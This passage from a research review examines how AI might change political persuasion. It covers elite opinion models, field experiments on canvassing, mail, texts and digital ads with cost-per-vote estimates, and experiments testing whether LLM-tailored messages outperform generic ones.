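Kunievsky then adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy. The two take turns in power, and only the one in power can move opinion. In the illustration, the second elite will overturn any majority if doing so costs less than 1, so only a majority of at least 70% is safe.

Suppose again that 60% of the public supports the first elite's current policy. If the first elite does nothing, its rival will get the policy it wants next time. If the first elite spends 0.25 to raise support to 70%, the majority becomes too expensive for the rival to overturn. The first elite has an even chance of still wanting this policy then, so the protection is worth 0.5. An elite with no rival would therefore lower support to 56.7%, while one that expects to hand over power would raise it to 70%. Kunievsky calls opinion at these levels a "semi-lock" region. The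 lock is only partial because the first elite may want the other policy by then, in which case the majority it protected supports the policy its rival wants.

Cheaper persuasion makes it harder to find a safe majority. The table applies Kunievsky's two-period formulas to the same illustration.

| Cost of moving opinion, for both elites | Smallest safe majority | What the first elite does with 60% support |
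|---|---|---|
| As above | 70% | Raises it to 70% |
| Half as much | 78% | Raises it to 78% |
| A quarter as much | 90% | Nothing, because reaching 90% costs too much |
| A tenth as much | None | Nothing, because no majority is safe |

In this model, a rival elite prevents division only while persuasion is fairly expensive. A moderate fall in cost makes the public more united, but a large fall lets the rival change public opinion wherever it stands. In Kunievsky's longer simulations, where the elites keep taking turns, low costs bring opinion back to an even split. Neither elite can stop the other from undoing its work, so each prefers a public that it can move cheaply when it returns to power.

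### Moving opinion in practice

These results depend on how much AI lowers the cost of changing minds, not just the cost of writing. If the cost of moving opinion fell by 5%, the saving from free writing in the earlier letter example, the smallest safe majority in the illustration would rise only from 70% to 70.5%. The dramatic results require AI to be much more persuasive than existing methods, or much cheaper at getting people's attention.

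A campaign's effect on opinion also fades. If it faded between the two decisions in the illustration by the same proportion as it did over five weeks in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the elite without a rival would lower support from 60% by only 1.8 points instead of 3.3. Real governments often wait years between major decisions on the same issue, so the value of shifting opinion in advance could be smaller still.

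The assumption that only the elite in power can persuade people fits a government that controls the main broadcasters better than an American campaign, where both parties advertise at the same time. The contest models probably describe such a campaign better. Kunievsky's model also ties each policy directly to public opinion about it, whereas most voters choose between candidates who take positions on many issues, so a party can often carry out an unpopular policy if voters like the rest of what it offers.

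Kunievsky measures polarization only by how close the public is to an even split between two policies. By this measure, a country divided 50–50 over a minor tax is more polarized than one where 80% of people hate the other 20%. Kunievsky acknowledges that other researchers measure the distance between the parties' supporters, or how much each side dislikes the other, which can grow even when views on policy don't change.

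An even split is useful to the elite only if people remain easy to persuade. If the two halves became hostile camps, moving even a few people to the other side might cost more than before. The model leaves this out, since the cost depends only on how many people change sides, not how strongly they feel. The elite wants many people near the middle who could go either way, which is close to the opposite of what most people mean by a polarized country.

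Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2025), in *AI and Social Media: A Political Economy Perspective*, use polarization in the more familiar sense of voters and parties moving further apart. In their model, platforms use AI to recommend content that keeps people engaged. Users see less that challenges their views, so they drift apart, and the parties follow them. Competition between parties also encourages platforms to earn money from targeted ads instead of subscriptions, and the ads divide voters further. When one party dominates, subscriptions are more profitable and this effect disappears. Political competition therefore increases polarization in this model but can reduce it in Kunievsky's. The two results are compatible because a public can split more evenly without its members moving further apart.

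## Field experiments on canvassing, calls, mail and advertising

In the models above, the effect of cheap campaigning depends on how much one more contact moves a voter. The economists had to assume that figure, but field experiments measure it. Over the past quarter century, American campaigns and researchers have randomly assigned millions of voters to get a visit, a call, a letter, a text, an ad or nothing. People wrote the messages and held the conversations, so the results are a benchmark for AI persuasion. These contacts had close to zero effect on vote choice in general elections and a small but clearly positive effect on turnout.

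### Persuasion in general elections

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 earlier studies of whether campaign contact changes which candidate Americans support, and added nine of their own. Among the earlier studies, a contact in the last two months before a general election persuaded an average of 0.13% of voters, or about one in 800. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that would fit the data, runs from −0.29 to 0.55 percentage points. The top of that range is about one voter in 175. The average effect was −0.02 points in experiments that used actual vote counts instead of surveys.

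Few of those studies had tested face-to-face conversation on enough people to be informative, so Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, a canvassing organization linked to the labor movement. It recruited voters by mail for online surveys on dozens of subjects, so that few would connect the surveys with a later visit from a canvasser. Canvassers then talked to some of these voters about the election and gave others, chosen at random, a placebo message. The researchers compared only people who answered the door, so voters whom nobody reached did not dilute the result.

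The canvassers asked each voter which issue mattered most to them and then described the candidates' records on it, tailoring the message during a live conversation much as a campaign chatbot would. In the experiments that measured opinion during the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect of these conversations on support was about −0.25 points, give or take two points. The canvassers had raised support for their candidate by 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, so the 2016 result wasn't simply due to a lack of skill.

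Timing made a large difference. Kalla and Broockman found four general-election campaigns in which researchers had contacted voters early and then surveyed them more than once. In three of the four, researchers also tested the same kind of contact close to the election.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured near or after the election | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
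| Mail, state legislature | +3.0 points | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| Television ads, governor | +5.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio senator | +5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | +5.8 | +1.9 | Not tested |

Only the effects in the first column of figures are statistically distinguishable from zero. The television effect disappeared within a week. A campaign that tested its canvassing in August would have concluded that it gained about six votes per hundred conversations, but it had gained none by election day. Most survey experiments, including those on chatbots, resemble the first column because researchers usually measure the effect immediately, often when no campaign is under way.

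### Why late contact fails

Kalla and Broockman argue that further messages are redundant in a general election because voters have already learned whatever they care to retain from weeks of news coverage, and most need only the party label beside each name. Fewer Americans than in the past hold views that conflict with their party's, so a message about a candidate's position on taxes or abortion usually gives voters one more reason to vote as they already intended.

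In the contest models, campaigning has little effect on the result because each side's effort cancels the other's. These experiments suggest that contact has little effect on voters in the first place. An opponent can't tell which voters are in the treatment group, so it can't answer the message for them alone. If contact worked, treated voters would therefore differ from untreated ones even with the other side campaigning, but the experiments show little difference.

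A defender of campaigning could object that an extra leaflet has no effect because earlier leaflets have already persuaded voters. For canvassing, Kalla and Broockman found that the vast majority of voters in their experiments had received no other persuasive visit. Contact also works in hard-fought primaries, where voters hear plenty from both sides. This only partly answers the objection, since someone who has never met a canvasser may still have seen hundreds of television ads making the same points.

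Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tested whether voters ignore new information out of loyalty or have simply heard it before. They ran four survey experiments during the 2020 presidential election, with 291 messages and 113,742 people. Participants changed their minds more when the information concerned a candidate they knew less about. Broockman and Kalla take this as evidence that voters do learn, but that campaigns rarely have anything new to tell them. This fits the finding in research on campaign spending that challengers gain more per dollar than incumbents. It also suggests that a better persuader would help most in contests where voters still have something to learn.

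Most of the experiments behind the near-zero average measured the effect of one additional contact, not a whole campaign. If ten contacts each moved 0.13% of voters and the effects added up, the total would be 1.3 points, enough to decide a close race but too small for most of these studies to detect. There was also little evidence on television and online ads in 2017, and most of the organizations that ran experiments leaned Democratic. But Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that such research probably overstates what campaigns achieve, because it isolates single messages from the noise of a real election.

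### Where persuasion works

The same methods work much better in contests without party labels. In ballot measure campaigns, Kalla and Broockman estimate that a contact has an average effect of 3.2 points, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 5.0. One of the studies behind that estimate, by Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton, randomly assigned whole precincts to receive mail about a dozen ballot measures. It is unusually convincing because this design let them measure the effect in official results. The mail moved the vote by between 1.6 and 2.8 points on ten of the twelve measures. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, the average effect is higher, at 4.5 points, but very uncertain, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4.

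There are also a few exceptions in general elections. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote to those who shared its position, telling them that the Republican incumbent did not consistently share it, which many hadn't known. The letters raised support for his opponent by 3.9 points. In North Carolina in 2016, one organization's canvassers left a flyer attacking the governor over a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The flyer appeared to win votes among Black residents and lose them among white residents. The organization had not expected this and removed many white voters from its list.

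Working America used early experiments in the same way to decide whom to visit in the presidential race. *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman 2017) reports a gain in one state of 5.6 votes per 100 conversations, compared with targeting by polls and intuition. The late results from Ohio and North Carolina are less reliable than the rest because they come from tracking voters before and after canvassers visited, without random assignment. Kalla and Broockman warn that all the exceptions could be flukes. If they are real, they depended on knowing something about individual voters that a campaign can learn only by surveying them or running an experiment. Most voters don't answer surveys, and using AI to write letters for free doesn't make them more likely to answer.

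Campaigns can also test the message instead of the audience. For *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Tappin, Slezak and colleagues obtained the complete archive of 146 experiments that 51 campaigns ran on the testing platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. A complete archive matters because campaigns and researchers are more likely to publicize the ads that worked. Effects varied between ads by a small but politically meaningful amount, and common theories of persuasion did not reliably predict which ads would work better. In 59 earlier survey experiments with ads from the 2016 presidential race, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck found small effects regardless of sender or viewer, averaging less than one percentage point on vote choice.

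If nobody can predict which ad will work, testing is worth paying for, but mainly for campaigns that can show the winning ad to many people. Suppose a $20,000 test finds an ad that is 30% more persuasive. For a campaign with $1 million of airtime, that improvement is worth as much as another $300,000 of advertising. For a campaign with $50,000 of airtime, it is worth $15,000, which is less than the test cost. AI can supply more ads to test, which makes testing more valuable, especially for campaigns that buy more airtime.

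Canvassers can also improve on the benchmark by talking for longer and listening more. In a Miami experiment published by Broockman and Kalla in 2016, canvassers spent about ten minutes asking voters about times when others had judged them for being different, and relating those experiences to the treatment of transgender people. The conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months. The experiment measured an attitude rather than a choice of candidate, so the result doesn't contradict the near-zero average. Such conversations are expensive because a canvasser can hold at most six in an hour. At $25 an hour, each one costs more than $4 in wages, before counting time spent walking or knocking on unanswered doors. As with paid phone calls, AI could save most of this cost if it did the job equally well.

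*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment from the 2024 election that tested much heavier exposure. Researchers encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube for several months, and paid some of them for correctly answering quizzes about the videos. Following the creators for pay moved participants' policy views to the left, and the most political creators also affected how people voted. These effects are larger than those of ordinary campaign contact, but a campaign buying thirty-second ads doesn't get the same kind of attention. Participants chose to keep watching someone they had come to know, and the researchers had to pay for that attention.

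### Getting supporters to vote

Turnout is easier to measure than candidate choice, but campaigns fail to reach most of the people they try to contact. J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, summarizes an early canvassing experiment in six cities. A visit raised turnout by 7.1 points among people canvassers could reach, but they reached only 14% to 45% of households, depending on the city. Averaged over all the households on the list, the gain was about one to three points.

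*Get Out the Vote* (Green and Gerber, 2023), a handbook now in its fifth edition, reviews the research on turnout. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* (Mann and Haenschen) reanalyzes the 240 American experiments in the handbook's 2019 edition, separating midterm and presidential elections from lower-profile contests such as primaries and local races. The table gives its results for midterm and presidential elections. For visits and calls, the figures are the effect on a person reached, multiplied by the middle value of the contact rates that Mann and Haenschen consider realistic.

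| Method | Effect on a person reached | Share reached | Effect per person targeted | Targets per extra vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing | 3.05 points | 25–30% | 0.84 points | 120 |
| Call from a volunteer | 2.28 | 10–12% | 0.25 | 400 |
| Call from a paid caller | 0.74 | 6% | 0.04 | 2,250 |
| Social pressure mail | – | – | 1.38 | 70 |
| Other mail | – | – | 0.28 | 360 |
| Text from a stranger | – | – | 0.22 | 450 |

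Social pressure mail reminds people that voting records are public, or hints that their neighbors may find out whether they voted. It is about five times as effective as other mail, but it annoys some recipients. Mann and Haenschen want more research on whether it turns people against the sender.

Most of these methods work better in low-profile elections, where canvassing raises turnout by 4.6 points among those reached instead of 3.05, and a text from a stranger raises it by 0.58 points instead of 0.22. People who skip a presidential election are harder to get to the polls than people who forgot about a local one, and other groups are already contacting them. Researchers often choose low-profile elections because large effects are easier to detect, so campaigns that apply their results to a presidential race will overestimate the effects. Only 40 of the 240 experiments took place in presidential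 years, when mail raised turnout by 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The figures are also uncertain enough to affect cost estimates. The confidence interval for canvassing runs from 1.2 to 4.9 points, and the estimate for texts rests on four experiments. Many of the studies are old, and paid callers reached 36% of the people they called in 1997 but only 6% in 2018.

### The cost of an extra voter

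A postcard campaign gives the cleanest example of the arithmetic. In 2022, VoteAmerica, a nonprofit that works to raise turnout, spent $49,952 on 104,068 postcards about voting and same-day registration. That is 48 cents each. Turnout among recipients rose by about 0.22 points, so

cost per extra voter = $0.48 ÷ 0.0022 ≈ $218

VoteAmerica used one design for each state, so almost none of the 48 cents went to writing. A candidate would gain fewer net votes than extra voters if some of those voters supported the opponent. If 80% of the people whom the postcards brought to the polls supported the candidate and 20% the opponent, each hundred extra voters would yield 60 net votes, at $364 per net vote.

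The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cost of Door-to-Door Canvassing Is $19 Per Vote, Research Finds* reports that the 2004 first edition of Green and Gerber's book put canvassing at $19 per vote, compared with $35 to $200 for phone calls and $59 to $200 for mail. The book assumed that a canvasser earning $16 an hour reached 12 people in that time. Each conversation therefore cost $1.33, and one in 14 produced an extra vote. Mann and Haenschen's more recent estimate of the effect in major elections implies that a campaign needs about 33 conversations per vote. At $25 an hour and the same pace, each vote costs $68, with a confidence interval of about $43 to $174. All of these figures double if a canvasser reaches only six people an hour, which seems more likely now that fewer people come to the door.

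Texts can be cheaper still. In an older interview, WNYC Studios' *The Mobilization Equation*, Donald Green discussed an estimate of $1.50 per vote for texts that cost six cents each, which implies that one in 25 recipients, all of whom had agreed to receive texts, voted because of the reminder. Mann and Haenschen's estimate for texts to strangers in major elections is nearly twenty times smaller, so at the same price per text a vote costs $27, with a range from $15 to $120. Before the 2016 election, campaign staff texted people from voter files and answered their questions individually, a job that AI can now do. In The Campaign Workshop's *Donald Green Shares the Latest Insights on Building Effective GOTV Programs*, Green puts the gain in turnout from these texts at 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. *Mobilizing Peripheral Partisan Voters* gives the average for texts in the 2019 edition as 0.29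 points, or one vote per 345 people. Answering replies therefore seems to add little, though none of these studies compared the two kinds of text directly.

Email and automated phone calls cost almost nothing, but Green and Gerber found in 2004 that neither had a detectable effect on turnout. In an interview with Columbia Magazine, Green called the belief that something very cheap must be cost-effective a "buyer's illusion."

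### What whole campaigns add

Experiments on single contacts might miss the combined effect of everything a campaign does. *Motivated or Mobilized?* (Miller 2025) estimates that effect with a structural model of how voters and candidates make decisions, fitted to county results from the 2008 to 2020 presidential elections. In the ten states with the most television advertising, 62.6% of adults voted for one of the two main candidates, compared with 56.5% elsewhere. Miller attributes about two-thirds of that gap to campaigning and a third to people being more willing to vote when the result is in doubt.

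By this estimate, campaigns bring nearly three million additional people to the polls in each presidential election. The average cost is about $150 per additional voter, but the next one costs about $250, because early spending reaches the people who are easiest to move. If the number of additional voters rose with a fixed power of spending, these figures would imply that doubling a campaign's budget raises that number by only about 50%. Miller thinks this explains why campaigns spend so much on contact that has little measured effect in experiments. Researchers usually measure the effect of one more message in a place already full of them, and neither candidate can cut back without giving the other an advantage, as the contest models also describe.

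The $150 and $250 figures are the costs of mobilization only, because voters in Miller's model can't be persuaded to switch sides. The three million voters include supporters of both candidates, so a net vote for either one would cost more. Miller also had to infer how hard each campaign worked from what would have been good strategy, although the results match the actual distribution of advertising fairly closely. In a simulation that capped both campaigns' budgets near the level of the 2008 public grant, races became closer but turnout fell. If AI made campaigning under a cap more effective, turnout might partly recover.

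### Digital advertising

Online ads are the form of contact closest to what generative AI can produce in bulk, and two very large experiments tested them in 2020. In one, Minali Aggarwal and colleagues studied an eight-month, $8.9 million program of social media ads against Donald Trump in five battleground states (abstract reprinted by Election Law Blog). The experiment covered two million voters whom the campaign considered persuadable and who had low or moderate knowledge of politics. The ads had no detectable effect on overall turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points (standard error 0.2) among likely Biden supporters and fell by 0.3 points among likely Trump supporters.

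The program cost about $4.45 per voter in the experiment. If the campaign spent evenly, each additional Biden-leaning voter cost at least $1,100, several times Miller's price for the marginal voter. The ads were meant to change minds, but the experiment used public records of who voted, which can't show whether anyone switched candidates. Still, if eight months of advertising moved turnout by less than half a point, a few free variations on the ads would probably not have made much difference.

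Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues instead removed political ads from the feeds of about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users for six weeks before the same election. They found no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates. Most presidential ads on the platforms had gone to the parties' own supporters, often to ask for money, so removing them took away little persuasion. Chen and colleagues calculated a cost of $100 per persuaded voter for video ads by assuming the size of the ads' effect, and given these results, that figure looks low for a presidential race.

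### What cheaper contact could buy

The experiments provide better numbers for the earlier example, in which a phone call costs $2 with a human caller and 40 cents with an AI caller. The table treats these figures as the cost of actually reaching a voter, and assumes that the AI is exactly as persuasive as human contact is in Kalla and Broockman's averages.

| Contest | Effect of a contact | Cost per vote at $2 | Cost per vote at 40 cents |
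|---|---|---|---|
| General election, best estimate | 0.13 points | $1,538 | $308 |
| General election, top of the range | 0.55 | $364 | $73 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 | $62 | $12 |
| Primary | 4.5 | $44 | $9 |

In a general election, an 80% cut in the price of a contact lowers the cost per vote to one a well-funded campaign might pay, but the effect assumed in that calculation could easily be zero, in which case contact would not be worth buying at any price. In a ballot measure campaign or a primary, contact was often worth buying already, and cheaper calls would let groups with a few thousand dollars afford it. If only the writing became free, a campaign would still save only about 5%, as in the letter example.

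Because the benchmark is so low, a more persuasive contact could also greatly reduce the cost per vote. Raising the effect of a contact in a general election from 0.13 to 0.5 points would lower the cost per vote as much as cutting the price of the contact by 74%. Canvassers who tailored their message to each voter's main concern didn't achieve that larger effect in 2016, so an AI system would have to do something they could not, such as remember every fact in a candidate's record or keep a reluctant voter talking for twenty minutes.

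## Experiments on tailoring messages to the recipient

Canvassers who tailored their pitch to each voter's main concern had no measurable effect on vote choice in the 2016 general election. An LLM can use a voter's age, party, job and personality to write a separate message for each of a million people. This is useful to a campaign only if a tailored message persuades more than the best single message it could send to everyone. In experiments that measured changes in opinion, messages that AI tailored to one person have usually done little or no better than a good general message. Some of the more impressive results come from comparing the tailored message with a weak alternative.

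### Three practices called targeting

"Targeting" can mean choosing whom to contact, choosing which finished message each person gets, or writing a new message for each person. Only the last is tailoring, but several of the papers below call it microtargeting.

Choosing whom to contact saves a campaign from spending money on people it can't persuade. If only one voter in five is open to persuasion, a campaign that could identify those voters and send letters only to them would cut its cost per net vote by 80%. Having AI write the letters for free doesn't help much with this, because the campaign still has to pay for surveys or for early experiments like Working America's.

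Choosing among finished messages for each recipient helps only if different messages work best for different people. Suppose ad A moves Democrats by 4 points and Republicans by 2, while ad B moves them by 3 and 1. Democrats respond more to both ads, but ad A works better for both parties, so the campaign should show it to everyone. Now suppose ad B instead moves Democrats by 1 point and Republicans by 5. Either ad alone would move an evenly split public by 3 points, and showing each party its better ad would move it by 4.5.

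An LLM that writes a new message for each voter relies on the same kind of difference, but it also has to predict what will persuade each person without test results for that message. A campaign that has tested its ads knows roughly how each group responded to them.

### Choosing among finished ads

Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested this kind of matching in 2022 and published the results in 2023. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first showed video ads to more than 23,000 people to learn which ads worked on whom. Some ads supported or opposed an immigration bill, and others concerned a universal basic income. The researchers then showed another 5,000 people the ad that had done best overall, a random ad, or the ad that a statistical model predicted would work best on someone like them.

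The matched ads were as much as 70% more effective than the best single ad. Matching on one characteristic, such as party affiliation, produced as large a gain as matching on up to four, and many American states already record party registration. If the 70% gain carried over to the earlier example of a $2 letter, the cost per net vote would fall from $400 to $235. But the gain differed substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

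Comparing tailored ads with the best single ad is a stricter test of tailoring than comparing them with a random ad. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) matched voters to one of five ads against Joe Biden and compared them with voters who got one of the five at random. The matched ads had an effect only among voters who weren't aligned with a party. Even there, part of any gain over a random ad comes from dropping the weak ads, which a campaign could do without knowing anything about individual voters.

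Matching also has a high fixed cost because someone must first show the ads to thousands of people. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that commercial advertisers have it easier because they can see who bought the product and keep adjusting, while votes are secret.

### Ads that people rate as persuasive

Early experiments with AI-written messages mostly asked people how persuasive they found an ad, which is easier to measure than a change of mind. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied openness to experience, a personality trait marked by a preference for novelty over the familiar. In the first two of their four studies, 440 and then 804 people in Britain rated ten real political ads from Facebook, which a computer model had already scored for their appeal to open people. For each standard deviation of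 mismatch between reader and ad, the rating fell by 0.07 or 0.08 on a scale from 1 to 5.

In the other two studies, AI models rewrote each ad in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. The effect of mismatch was 0.01 with GPT-3, just short of statistical significance, and 0.03 with ChatGPT. Matching people to ads rewritten by ChatGPT therefore had less than half the effect of matching them to existing ads, even though the researchers had picked the ten pairs of rewrites that differed most.

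Simchon and colleagues argued that small effects add up, and calculated that better matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. That many changed votes would be enormous in an election, but they counted people as persuaded if they rated the ad above the middle of the scale, whether or not they agreed with it or would vote differently.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues tested more traits in seven small studies with 1,788 participants in all. In one, ChatGPT wrote five speeches in favor of climate action, each appealing to a different moral value. People who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority preferred the speech that appealed to that value, but the researchers found no such preference for care or purity.

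The researchers also asked how much of $100 people would donate to the politician giving the speech. When participants read all five speeches, those who were one standard deviation more liberal offered about $2 more to politicians who appealed to typically liberal values. In a stricter version, 320 people each read only one speech. They still rated a speech that matched their politics as more persuasive, but the match had no detectable effect on what they would donate. Reading several speeches in a row may have drawn attention to differences that people would otherwise have ignored.

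People can rate an ad as persuasive without changing their minds. Simchon and colleagues defend using such ratings by citing a review of earlier research that found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message's persuasiveness and their attitudes or intentions. At that level, ratings account for about a sixth of the variation in attitudes or intentions, which may be good enough to weed out bad ads but is a poor basis for predicting votes. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, noted that people rated LLM messages as more persuasive when the messages suited their personality, but none of the three studies that had measured attitudes by then found a significant gain from tailoring.

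The same doubt applies to research on warning labels. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that people rated ads suited to their personality as more persuasive even when a pop-up warned them about the targeting. Matz and colleagues found that people preferred matching iPhone ads even after learning that an AI had written them to suit different personalities. So disclosure probably won't stop people from liking ads that suit them, although it might make them less willing to vote for the sponsor.

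### Messages that change opinions

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured opinions directly in an experiment with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4, then the best model available to the public, wrote arguments of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some arguments used between one and nine facts about the participant, such as age, religion, job and party, while others used false details about the participant or none. A control group read no argument. The table shows how far each kind of message moved support, in percentage points.

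| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to false facts | Not tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The untailored message did better on average, though the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported P value, runs from about 3.6 points worse for tailoring to just under 1 point better. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader didn't detectably help either.

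The NATO results show that the apparent benefit of tailoring depends heavily on what the tailored message is compared with. A message tailored to its recipient beat one tailored to somebody else by 4.7 points, but the untailored message beat both. Simchon and colleagues compared only better and worse matches, as did Matz and colleagues in all but one of their studies. That study included generic ads, but its ads were for sneakers and weekends in Rome, not political causes.

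Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may depend more on the policy than on the reader. An untailored message can use the strongest argument, while a model given the reader's age, religion and job may choose a weaker one because it seems to fit those details. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what particular groups believe, or have relied on stereotypes.

In May 2024, Argyle, Busby and colleagues ran two similar experiments, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). They asked 1,862 people about immigration and 1,819 about whether teachers should bring their own political views into the classroom. GPT-4 then argued against each participant's position. Some participants read a generic argument, others one that drew on their traits and views, and the rest had a short conversation with the model. The effects were mostly between 2.5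 and 4 points, and tailoring did not clearly add to them.

Argyle and colleagues designed the experiments to detect differences of about 2 points. If a generic message moves people by 3 points and tailoring adds 1, an experiment of this size could easily miss the difference, but the campaign would gain a third more votes per contact and its cost per vote would fall by a quarter. The results rule out a dramatic advantage for tailoring, but not a smaller one that would still be useful to a campaign.

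### A correction to a much-cited result

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to find a much larger benefit. The researchers recruited 900 people to debate 30 topics, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Some of the human and AI opponents could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

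The researchers compared everything with debates between two people who knew nothing about each other. GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds that participants would end up closer to their opponent's view by 81%. Without the information, GPT-4 raised them by 22%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the 81% combines two changes, replacing a human with GPT-4 and telling GPT-4 about the participant. The second change alone comes to

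1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49

or a 49% increase in the odds. That would turn a 50% chance into a 60% chance, which is still a lot for six facts about a person.

The 2025 paper reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (September 2026) fixed a calculation error, which raised the P value to 0.07. With about 150 debates in each of the two AI groups, the experiment can't establish whether personal information helped, because the confidence interval runs from a 3% fall in the odds to a 128% rise. The finding that GPT-4 with personal information beat human debaters still stands. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), released a month after the correction, misreads the larger figure, 81.2%, as the gain from personalization alone and calls personalization's role in LLM persuasion "decisive".

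All these experiments used GPT-4 or older models, which are much less capable than current ones. A much larger study with newer models, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that personalization added less than one percentage point. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) still describes the evidence as mixed, because some studies find an advantage and other large ones find little advantage over a strong generic prompt.

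### Which facts about a person matter

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the seven small studies, responded to Hackenburg and Margetts in a published letter. They argued that simple demographic facts were never likely to help, and that a writer needs to know about the recipient's personality or values. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that party, race and age have long been among the best predictors of political attitudes. They added that campaigns can get these facts, while most cannot find out a voter's personality.

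That second point may not hold for long. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) describes a later review by Teeny and Matz, who point out that people confide in chatbots, so their chat histories could reveal a great deal about them. A company that held those histories would have an advantage that most campaigns couldn't readily buy. Teeny and Matz read the research more favorably than Hackenburg and Margetts do, and see better results from personalized messages as a common finding. But even they think AI is, for now, more useful for deciding who should see an ad than for rewriting it.

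Yamil Velez, Patrick Liu and Scott Clifford used a different kind of information, the reason a person gives for their opinion. In *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), an LLM asked people about a political issue they felt strongly about and identified the belief they described as central to their view. It then wrote a factual argument against either that belief or another relevant belief they hadn't mentioned. For example, if someone opposed a higher minimum wage because they thought it destroyed jobs, the LLM could argue against that belief or against one about prices.

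Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they addressed, and the effect was still there a week later. But arguments against the central belief changed people's overall attitude more, and for longer. In an interview on Luttrell's podcast *Opinion Science*, Velez discussed how this could explain why fact-checking often corrects a false belief without changing the opinion that seemed to rest on it. People may accept the correction easily because the belief wasn't why they held the opinion.

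This is probably the most promising form of tailoring, though the comparison was again with a less relevant argument rather than the best general one. How much tailoring would add depends on how varied people's reasons are. Suppose an argument moves people by 6 points if it addresses their main reason and by 2 points otherwise. If 60% of opponents share the same main reason, a general message about it moves the group by 4.4 points on average, and perfect tailoring raises that to 6. If ten reasons are equally common, the best general message moves the group by only 2.4 points, so perfect tailoring would more than double the effect.

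That might help explain why results vary so much by issue. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, tailored messages did anywhere from 4.7 points worse than untailored ones, on China, to 1.7 points better, on digital privacy. If they had studied only one of these issues, they might have concluded that tailoring was harmful or that it was mildly useful. Most of the other political experiments covered only one or two issues. Salvi and colleagues covered 30, but with only five debates per issue under each set of conditions.

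Learning people's reasons is also harder than looking up their party, though a chatbot could ask people for their reasons at the start of a conversation and respond immediately.

### Tailoring compared with testing

If a campaign already has the data and an LLM can tailor a $2 letter for one cent, tailoring pays for itself once it makes the letter 0.5% more effective. Campaigns may therefore tailor almost everything they send, but that wouldn't show that tailoring works. If it made letters 10% more effective, the cost per net vote would fall from $400 to about $365. If it instead performed as badly as it did on average in Hackenburg and Margetts, the cost would rise to about $515. A campaign that tailors its letters without checking the results could therefore lose more than it saves on writers.

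Campaigns can also use cheap writing to produce many general messages, test them and send everyone the best one. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford looked at Simchon and colleagues' data and found that ratings differed far more between ads than they did between matched and unmatched recipients of the same ad. Campaign staff are poor at guessing which ad will work, partly because they judge ads by their own reactions and follow politics far more closely than most swing voters. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, by Hewitt and colleagues, found from 617 campaign ads that theories of persuasion are not reliable guides either.

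The gain from testing depends on how much messages differ and how accurately the test measures them:

expected gain = c × s × √(s² ÷ (s² + e²))

Here s is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects, and e is the typical error in measuring each one. c is how many standard deviations above average the best message is likely to be, which is about 1.5 for ten messages and 2.5 for a hundred.

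Suppose the average message moves opinion by 4 points, s is 1 point, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. The campaign can afford 6,250 survey respondents and divides them equally among the messages.

| Messages tested | Respondents for each | Expected gain over an average message |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,250 | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 625 | 1.1 |
| 20 | about 310 | 1.1 |
| 100 | about 60 | 0.8 |

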